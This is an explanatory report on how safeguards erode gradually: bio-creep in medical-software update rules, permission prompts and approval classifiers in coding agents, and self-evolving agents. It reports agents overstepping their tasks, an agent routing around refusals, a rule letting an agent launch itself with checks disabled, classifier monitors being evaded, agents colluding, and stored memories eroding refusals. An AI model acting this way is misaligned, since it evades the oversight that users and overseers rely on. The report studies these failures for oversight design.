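In a non-inferiority test, a new treatment passes if it is worse than the existing one by no more than a set margin. Suppose the existing drug cures 80 percent of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points. The maker of a new drug must collect enough data to rule out a cure rate below 75 percent. Doctors may accept a small loss if the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Researchers compare the new drug with the existing one because giving patients a placebo can be unethical when a good treatment exists.

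Losses can add up when each new drug becomes the comparison for the next trial. If the original drug cures 80 percent of patients and each trial allows a loss of up to 4 points, drugs that cure 76, 72, 68 and 64 percent can pass successive trials, for a total loss of 16 points. If 60 percent of patients would recover without treatment, the last drug provides only a fifth of the original benefit.

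Bio-creep is a gradual decline through a series of replacements, each shown to be not much worse than the last. Feng and colleagues treat it as a known hazard of non-inferiority trials. They cite a 2008 article on it by the statistician T. R. Fleming but do not describe a real series of drugs that declined this way.

Software is more exposed to the hazard than drugs are. A company can propose a new model every month, and it sees how earlier proposals performed before it designs the next one. Software also tends to have several measures of quality, which can hide a decline. Under the standard that Feng and colleagues use, an update is acceptable if it is within the margin on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 percent. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The next does the reverse. Each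 update improved one measure, but both measures are now at 78.75 percent.

### Comparing with the latest, the first or every version

Feng and colleagues tested several rules for approving updates automatically. The main difference between them is which earlier version a proposed update must match. If every test gave the right answer, the rules would set these limits on sensitivity, and the same limits on specificity, with a margin of 0.05:

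| An update must be acceptable compared with | Lowest level the rule allows |
|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 0.05 lower after every update, without end |
| The first version | 0.05 below the first version |
| Every approved version | 0.05 below the best approved version |

Comparing an update with the latest approved version is a step test. Comparing it with the first version provides a fixed reference, but an update could lose every improvement made since then and still pass. Comparing it with every approved version also protects those improvements.

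The researchers tested the rules on simulated patients and ran each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, the company proposed models that slowly got worse over 200 periods by alternating small losses and smaller gains, as in the example above. In another, which lasted 100 periods, the models improved for 15 periods and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, switching every ten periods. The table shows the final sensitivity and specificity, which were almost equal to each other in every case.

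| Rule | Slow decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never update | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 0.71 |

In the slow decline, comparing each update with the latest version let sensitivity fall from 0.788 to 0.715 over about nine approved updates. Out of 1,000 patients with the disease, the program would miss 285 instead of 212. The total loss was larger than the margin, so the final model would have failed a direct comparison with the original.

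More data would have made the decline faster. Each proposed model really was acceptable compared with its predecessor, so more precise tests would have approved more of them. Feng and colleagues increased the amount of monitoring data in each period, which if anything helped the harmful updates pass.

Comparing each update with the first version stopped the slow decline just as well as comparing it with every version, but it worked less well when quality rose and fell. The original model was mediocre, at 0.70, so after a better model reached 0.80, the company could replace it with a far worse one and still pass. Under this rule the software changed more than 40 times in 100 periods and ended at 0.75. That final figure depends partly on where in the cycle the simulation stopped, but the average over the whole run was also lower, at about 0.77 versus 0.79 for the rule that checks every version.

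The step test did slightly better than any other rule in this second simulation, with an average of 0.79 and a final level of 0.80. This is probably because the models in the bad periods got worse on both measures, so they failed even when compared with their immediate predecessors. A step test can therefore work well against obvious setbacks, but it fails when each loss is small and comes with an improvement in something else.

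Good updates take longer to pass when each is checked against every approved version. Feng and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a company that retrained its model on a growing set of patient records for 40 periods. Under every rule that allowed updates, the model's sensitivity ended at about 0.95, while the original model stayed at 0.57. But the average sensitivity over the simulation was 0.92 when every update went through at once and 0.83 when each had to match all approved versions. Most of the delay came from testing at all, since comparing updates with only the latest version gave an average of 0.84.

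### Error budgets

The limits in the first table assume that every test result is correct. But a bad model can look good by chance in one sample of patients. A test at the usual 5 percent level will pass a model just outside the margin about one time in 20. If a company proposes 100 such models, about five will pass.

Feng and colleagues therefore added an error budget to the rule that checks every version. The budget caps the expected number of bad approvals within a window of time. They set it at 0.2 for any window of 15 periods, or about one bad approval in every five windows. An approval counts as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it, so the budget covers slow decline as well as bad luck.

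Each proposal uses part of the budget, and a smaller part requires stronger evidence. If there is one proposal per period and the company divides the budget evenly, each gets a little over 1 percent. This is the chance that a bad model will pass, so the test is stricter than the usual one. When a proposal leaves the window, its part becomes available again. The comparisons with older versions do not need separate budgets because the procedure runs them from the oldest version to the latest and stops at the first failure.

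The guarantee applies to each window, not to the product's whole life. A cap of 0.2 per window still allows an expected total of two or three bad approvals over 200 periods. A company could promise no more than 0.2 for all time, but then it would never get any of the budget back. Divided evenly, that budget leaves 0.1 percent for each of 200 proposals, or 0.01 percent for each of 2,000.

Such strict tests reject nearly everything, including good updates. If a test at the 5 percent level would detect an improvement 80 percent of the time, a test at the 0.1 percent level with the same number of patients would detect it about 27 percent of the time, and one at the 0.01 percent level about 11 percent. Over the years, the error budget for each new proposal approaches zero, and so does the chance of approving anything.

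One way around this, which Feng and colleagues tested, is to increase a company's budget each time it proves that a new model is better than the last one that earned an increase. They did not reward approvals alone, because a company could collect those by switching back and forth between two equally good models. In most of the simulations, this variant gave nearly the same results as the plain budget.

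They also suggest giving up full automation. Human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, and the company could use an automatic rule to release updates in between. This would work only if the experts also looked at older versions. If they accepted the current model as the new starting point, it could lose up to another 0.05 after every review.

### When the best model keeps changing

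All these rules assume that a model that is better today will still be better next year. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when this is false by simulating models whose accuracy rose and fell in waves. Each proposed model was worse on average than the one in use, but its wave was half a cycle out of step with the current model's, so it looked better at certain times.

Even the rule that checks every version sometimes approved a worse model at such a moment. It ended at 0.63, while the original model ended at 0.77. Part of that gap arose because the simulation stopped at a point in the cycle that favoured the original. Over the whole run, the rule averaged 0.69 and the original model 0.71. When the waves were in step, so that the ranking of the models never changed, the rule made almost no mistakes. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before relying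 on such a rule.

A locked model is not safe under changing conditions either, because patients and medical practice change around it. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a system that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing, and shifts its trust towards those that have recently made fewer errors:

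new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × loss)

Here the loss measures a strategy's recent errors on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how fast the weights change. With λ at 1.6, about the value in Feng's simulations, the ratio of the weight of a strategy with a steady loss of 0.1 to that of one with a steady loss of 0.3 would grow by a factor of 1.4 per period. If they started with equal weights, the better one would have 96 percent of the total weight after ten periods.

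The system can also abstain and leave the case to the doctor. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss, which people set in advance. Feng proved that the average loss, counting abstentions, will not exceed this value by more than a chosen margin, provided that conditions change by no more than a known amount per period. The value does not depend on any earlier version of the software, so it serves as a fixed reference.

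In the simulations, Feng set the cost of abstaining equal to the original model's loss and the margin at 60 percent of that cost, so the system's predictions could have been considerably worse than the original's without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a good year can make up for a bad month. The system did much better than the guarantee required. A version with 12 strategies matched or beat the best single strategy in all four simulations, although the best strategy differed between simulations.

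Feng also replayed ten years of records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston, using a model that predicted which patients would die in hospital. The model was retrained every quarter, and most of the retrained versions were good. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every update immediately gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and Feng's system came close at about 0.08.

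During that replay the system shifted steadily towards approving everything. This looks like normalization of deviance, because a run of good results made the safeguard less strict. But the system used the known outcome for every patient, not just the absence of complaints, and could return to abstaining if losses rose. Without those outcomes the similarity would be more worrying. Feng and colleagues had already pointed out that some diagnoses take many months to confirm. A test result can also change how doctors treat a patient, so nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Selective labels cause the same problem in fraud detection.

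### What an American change control plan contains

Congress gave the FDA's 2019 idea a legal basis in December 2022. A company can now submit a predetermined change control plan together with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make the planned updates without a new application for each. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the FDA's guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission.

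A plan has three parts, which are the same in the current guidance as in the version that the FDA (2024) issued the previous December. The 2024 version describes them in detail:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists the specific changes it intends to make, how often it will make them, and whether people or software will put them into effect. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, all of which the company can test.
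- **Modification protocol.** The company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance. If an update fails for reasons that the company cannot resolve, the company must record the failure and leave the update out.
- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative impact.

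The FDA gives the example of software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure in intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, an update must do this significantly while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again.

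In the same example, the manufacturer discovers that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the company needs a new submission, because the plan did not cover it or say how to test it. A company also generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself, and probably needs one if it makes a planned change without following the agreed method. The FDA can treat a device that departs from its plan as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell and can lead to seizure.

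The plans can cover software that updates itself continuously. For such devices, the FDA says only that it may help if the manufacturer sets clear limits on the range of automatic updates, and it advises companies to consult its staff beforehand.

### A limit on each change or on the total

The 2024 guidance recommends that companies compare each updated device with both the original and the last modified version, so it does not rely on a step test. The impact assessment also has to consider all the planned changes together. In the alarm example, the margin limits total change because it is always measured from the original device. However, no numerical limit applies to all devices, and each plan has its own pass marks. The guidance is a set of recommendations, but the law requires companies to follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

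Comparing an update with only the first and latest versions is also weaker than comparing it with every earlier version. Suppose the original alarm catches 90 percent of emergencies and the plan uses a margin of 5 points for both comparisons. Retraining raises the figure to 95 percent. Two later updates reduce false alarms but lower the figure to 91 and then 87 percent. Each loses only 4 points compared with the version before, and 87 is within 5 points of the original 90, so both updates pass both comparisons. Yet the alarm now misses 13 percent of emergencies, up from 5 percent at its best. The rule that checks every version would have rejected the last update because 87 is 8 points below 95. A manufacturer could write that rule into its plan, but the guidance does not include it.

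Decline could also spread from one device to another. Companies bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, known as the predicate. If a series of updates had made the predicate worse, a new device might only have to match the worse version. The law prevents this by requiring a comparison with the predicate as it was before any changes under its plan.

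This protection has a limit, because the updated device can itself serve as a predicate if the manufacturer makes a new submission for it and the FDA clears it. The manufacturer has to summarise its changes, and the FDA needs to understand how the device performs now, but the agency does not intend to review again whether changes made properly under the plan were adequate. A new submission can therefore move the reference point. Whether small losses accumulate across submissions would depend on whether reviewers also look back at the original device.

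### How companies have used the plans

The plans are becoming more common. Medtech Insight's *International Regulators Issue Final Cybersecurity Guidance* carried a notice, apparently from the summer of 2025, that the FDA had authorised around 107 devices with such plans. One was PathAI's AISight Dx, which manages digital images of tissue samples.

Other countries may follow. In August 2026 the IMDRF (2026), a forum of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the document sets out principles for regulators who want to write their own rules and lists what a manufacturer's plan should contain. In the same month, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are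 on the market.

The count of 107 covers authorised plans, not the updates companies have made under them, so it does not show whether any device has become better or worse. The evidence for bio-creep in medical software therefore still comes from simulations, and the simulations that show it most clearly used proposals that Feng and colleagues designed to cause it.

The 2024 guidance may lead to better evidence. It recommends that a device's public summary list the planned changes and the tests they must pass, and that the label describe the updates made and the device's current performance. If manufacturers follow this advice, a researcher could collect a device's successive labels and compare the latest performance figures with those for the original version. The comparison would be fair only if the manufacturer had tested both versions on similar patients.

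## Permission prompts and standing approvals in coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer can take a second in the middle of other work to widen what the agent is allowed to do, without asking anyone. By contrast, a company that updates a medical device usually needs a regulator's permission or an agreed plan.

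### From one approval to a standing rule

In its Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. If a user approves the test command `npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves an allow-rule, `npm test *`, where the asterisk matches any further text. Users can also write allow-rules by hand, as broad as they like.

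Anthropic and its documentation of the permission modes describe several ways to approve more than one action:

| The user's choice | What then runs without a prompt | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | This command only | Once |
| "Don't ask again" for a command | Commands that match the saved rule | Until someone removes the rule |
| Accept-edits mode | File edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the project folder | While the mode is on |
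| Bypass mode | Almost everything | While the mode is on |

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that restricts which files and network connections its commands can reach. It asks the user for approval when a command needs access outside the sandbox. Users can approve the action once, approve that type of action for the session, or write lasting rules.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that always-allow choices "silently widen the trusted surface." A saved allow-rule needs no renewal, whereas Mulloy had to sign a new waiver for each shuttle flight at NASA.

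### Why a Python rule permits almost anything

The command `python` runs whatever Python program it is given. Suppose an agent often runs a harmless script with `python report.py`, and the user, tired of approving it, allows every command that begins with `python`. Claude Code checks this rule against the text of the command, not what the program does. The agent could then run `python cleanup.py` without asking, even if that script deletes a folder or sends passwords to a stranger. It could also run code without a script file, because `python -c` runs code written directly in the command.

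A separate rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would not help, because Python can delete files without the text `rm` appearing in the command. The user meant to approve one script but has approved nearly anything the user's account can do.

A single approval can have the same flaw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. The reports show how such damage happens but not how often, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

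UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that programmers had published on GitHub. Of these, 14.5 percent let the agent run any Python program without asking, 14.4 percent any Node (JavaScript) program, and 22.2 percent any `rm` command. Only 1.1 percent contained a rule that blocked anything. Programmers usually keep these files private, so those who published them may not be typical.

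UpGuard also warned about `find`, which 29 percent of the files allowed. This search command can start other programs. Claude Code's current version prompts the user before `find` deletes files or runs another program, even if a rule allows `find` in general. Some other tools lack this protection. A rule for `devbox run *`, for example, also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder.

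The problem also occurs outside Anthropic's product. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had a rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with its permission checks turned off.

### What the usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about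 9 percent for more experienced users.

The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, a user would have had to run about five a day. The figures for experienced users therefore come from very heavy users, who may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

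A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people are reviewing requests carelessly. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. At OpenAI, an automated reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. People also reject plans when they want a different design, as well as when they see a danger.

The settings data are more worrying. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands an agent uses to run programs, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which amount to nearly the same thing. Almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one if these are shares of all active users, but only about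 half did, or 24 percent of active users, if they are shares of users with rules.

62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Some of the growth in allow-rules could come from accumulation. Rules stay in place until someone removes them, so the share of users who have one can rise even if nobody becomes less careful.

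The settings also loosen less gradually than NASA's limit on O-ring damage did. A user who has been approving each script can add a single rule that allows every Python program. Any gradual change would be in how closely people read the prompts before they add that rule.

### One dangerous command among many

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

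The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. Both the testers and the classifier allowed 110 of the dangerous commands.

Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many, would explain the decline. But it does not explain why testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands even near the start, before a long series of harmless prompts could have worn them down.

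Anthropic tested its own product and used the result to justify making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. On the other hand, real dangers are often harder to recognise than the commands in this test. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the prompt late may have differed from those who saw it early.

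An independent experiment produced results more favorable to human supervisors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

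The group with standing rules blocked the least. Its rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that judged every action and 14.5 points below the automated reviewer's, so people who judged every action blocked about 6 points more than the automated reviewer. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it does not match the large gap in Anthropic's test. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, and people may find it easier to judge a purchase than a shell command.

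The standing rules failed mostly because people approved excessive actions when prompted. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide when the action came up. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, a person approved 133 at the prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

### Complacency or earned trust

One reading of these figures is that people grow complacent. They approve a command without reading it, nothing bad happens, and they read the next one less carefully. Rehberger predicted this, and some programmers report it in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8 percent said they watched an agent less closely after it had worked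 reliably several times. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

Some approvals come from fatigue or deadlines rather than normalization of deviance. In a small study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. Their reason resembles U.S. Bank's shortage of investigators more than NASA's confidence in the O-rings. The saved rule looks the same either way, so Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a considered preference. Software that learned from those clicks could wrongly count a tired user's approvals as evidence of trust.

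Delegating more can be a sign of skill. Anthropic's February study suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when needed, which would explain why automatic approvals and interruptions rise together. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) adds some support from about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Users whom a classifier rated as experts set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often.

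In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 69.2 percent said they interrupted or redirected agents. These figures are self-reported, however, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment did far worse with plainly dangerous commands.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), then because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Its product also started everyone with manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people changing a default they disliked.

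An independent collection of session logs shows both active supervision and growing delegation. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, about 69 percent from Claude Code, from programmers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in another 45.7 percent, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Yet the agent wrote nearly all the code that users saved to the project in over 50 percent of sessions in recent months, up from under 20 percent in February.

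In those sessions, users kept 65 percent of the agent's code, compared with 56 percent when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the code may have been better or users may have checked it less. The code also introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code written by people alone, which suggests that users who push back on visible failures still miss less visible ones. The logs do not record whether anyone read a permission prompt.

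Both readings are partly right, because they concern different kinds of supervision. There is good evidence that people watch where an agent is heading and judge its results, but little evidence that they reliably check individual commands. Reviewing results is often enough for programming mistakes, which tests can reveal and people can undo by restoring an earlier version of the code. It comes too late to prevent a leaked password or a deleted database. Trust earned on ordinary tasks can justify fewer prompts for reversible actions, but a standing approval to run Python also covers irreversible ones.

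### A classifier in place of the prompt

Some remedies reduce the number of prompts without making the approval rules much broader. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. *Options, Not Clicks* tested standing approvals that applied only within a stated boundary. People chose these bounded approvals 3.5 times as often as they chose unrestricted approvals in the comparison system. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends allowing `cargo test`, which runs one project's tests, rather than every command that starts with `python`.

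Anthropic went further and replaced most prompts with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether an action may run. This "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in it unless a setting says otherwise. It handles an action roughly as follows:

1. **Apply the user's rules.** Narrow allow-rules still work. Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as those for any shell command or any Python program.
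2. **Let routine work through.** Most actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder, run without review.
3. **Review the rest.** The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not read the agent's explanations, which could be persuasive but wrong, or the contents of files and web pages, which could contain an attacker's instructions.
4. **Return a refusal.** If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

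Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a trade-off in the third step. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But on a set of 52 real actions where an agent had gone too far, it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. Anthropic loosened the filter to reduce false alarms, as the tuning committee at U.S. Bank might have done, but it measured and published the resulting increase in missed actions.

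In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without agreeing that it could overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as a standing approval, as a tired person might.

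The classifier later improved after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples and recommended changes. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. As with the medical software updates, a better average can hide cases that the new version handles worse.

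Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Also, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

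OpenAI's Auto-review similarly reviews actions at the edge of the Codex sandbox. In an illustrative internal snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. Auto-review refused seven, and only three ended with a question to the user. It caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers found ways to mislead it and that it does not review actions inside the sandbox.

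Whether a classifier is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had called such pauses an important kind of oversight.

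### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user to decide. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users cannot change either limit. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

The second limits work differently. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of actions, as in Anthropic's test, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 actions. A long turn alone would not trip Codex's limit, which requires a fifth of recent reviews to end in refusal.

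Both limits count only the actions that the reviewer blocks, so they can catch an agent that keeps attempting actions a working classifier blocks, but not a classifier that has become too lenient. Such a classifier would block fewer actions and so trigger human review less often. The person reviewing may also have lost the habit of reading prompts.

In unattended runs, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic's earlier design ended such a run when it reached a limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. The agent can then look for another route, which is often useful but can defeat the purpose of the refusal. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex had stopped asking and carried on another way. The programmer could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits.

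The classifier also changes. It originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now defaults to Sonnet 5, and users can choose another model. Each change could move the effective threshold even if the user's rules stay the same. Auto mode suspends some of the user's old rules, including any that allow every Python program, but they remain in the settings file, and Claude Code restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

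## Agents and monitors that change with experience

A coding agent usually gains standing permissions when a user clicks to grant them. Some agents also change their own behaviour by saving notes, rewriting their instructions or training on their own results, and no person has to approve each change.

### How an agent changes itself

An agent's language model stays the same between tasks unless someone retrains it, but the text it receives with each task can change. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes this in OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model as a long-lived assistant. OpenClaw adds a file of operating instructions and a file about tools to every turn. The instructions tell the agent to begin by reading other files, including its memory and daily logs. The agent can also add to what it will read later. When Bau Lab's agents needed email, they installed a mail program, sent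 messages and wrote down the set-up for future sessions.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that an agent can rewrite as it gains experience: its instructions, how it stores and retrieves memories, and its saved tools. For example, if a user complains that a summary for the family doctor was incomplete, the agent might add "always include the full record" to its instructions. It could then send the same record to an employer who asked only for a date. Das and colleagues call changes "guardrail erosion" when they weaken an agent's rules about when to ask for confirmation or refuse to act.

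Further training changes the model itself. In the Absolute-Zero method, a model invents coding tasks and tries to solve them, and a training program adjusts the model based on the results. People cannot read the resulting changes in billions of numerical weights the way they can read a new note in a memory file.

### Stored successes

Agents can become less safe even if they store only harmless experience. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents carry out ordinary web and household tasks and save a short lesson from each. The agents retrieved the three most relevant lessons for each new task. The researchers then gave them harmful requests and measured the share they carried out. That share rose for all seven models on all three sets of requests. On one set for web agents, it rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from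 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the lessons with general instructions of the same length, because any extra text can distract a model. GPT-4o then carried out 38 percent of the harmful web requests, almost the same as with no memory. The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the rise, probably because they describe how to finish a task but never when to refuse one.

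Some of the rise in harmful actions reflects greater competence rather than a looser standard. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which an agent switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. In the household tests, 18 to 39 percent of these switches, depending on the model, happened mainly because the lessons had corrected the format of the agent's output. Before that, the agent had been harmless only because its commands did not work. Saving examples of refusals limited the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

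Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured a larger drop. Their agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on software problems and summarised the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 percent with the strategies in its prompt. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, and it neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised its refusal rate only to 66.9 percent.

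Shao and colleagues also let a program spend 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps an agent used for coding. They kept the version with the best coding score, which did not take refusals into account. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new sequence seemed harmless, since it only produced three answers and combined them. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request can do more harm.

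### When skipping a check pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to NASA's reasoning, in which success without a precaution makes the precaution seem unnecessary. A model could solve maths problems by reasoning alone, which lost it 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which lost it 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

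Using the tool deducts an extra 0.5 points. On an easy problem, it is worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points (0.5 divided by 1.2). On a hard problem, the threshold is 10 percentage points (0.5 divided by 5). Skipping the tool is therefore usually sensible for simple arithmetic, but success there is little evidence that skipping it is sensible for harder problems.

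Han and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool. They then showed it up to five easy problems, kept the results in its prompt and tested it on hard problems. The table gives the results for the version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

| Easy problems seen first | Used the tool on hard problems | Solved hard problems |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
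| 2 | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 45.2% |

The figures show a steady decline, with the largest drop after the first easy problem, though the researchers describe it as a tipping point. Using the tool was a trained habit rather than a safety rule. Still, the model applied a lesson from cases where the precaution hardly mattered to cases where it did.

Experience can also make agents more likely to follow a rule if breaking it fails. In another test, Han and colleagues had eight agents decide whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent; otherwise it shrank by 20 percent. Collusion spread over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early failures often drove collusion almost to zero.

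Users can also give an agent the wrong incentive. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who criticised safe answers that had a drawback and praised risky shortcuts. Over three rounds of tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's failure rate rose from 73.5 to 94.0 percent with this feedback and from 75.9 to 84.3 percent without it. The researchers had planted misleading entries in the agent's memory, which helps explain the high initial rates. The difference between the two final rates is a better measure of the feedback's effect, but it amounts to only eight of 83 test cases.

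### Slow decline and sudden jumps

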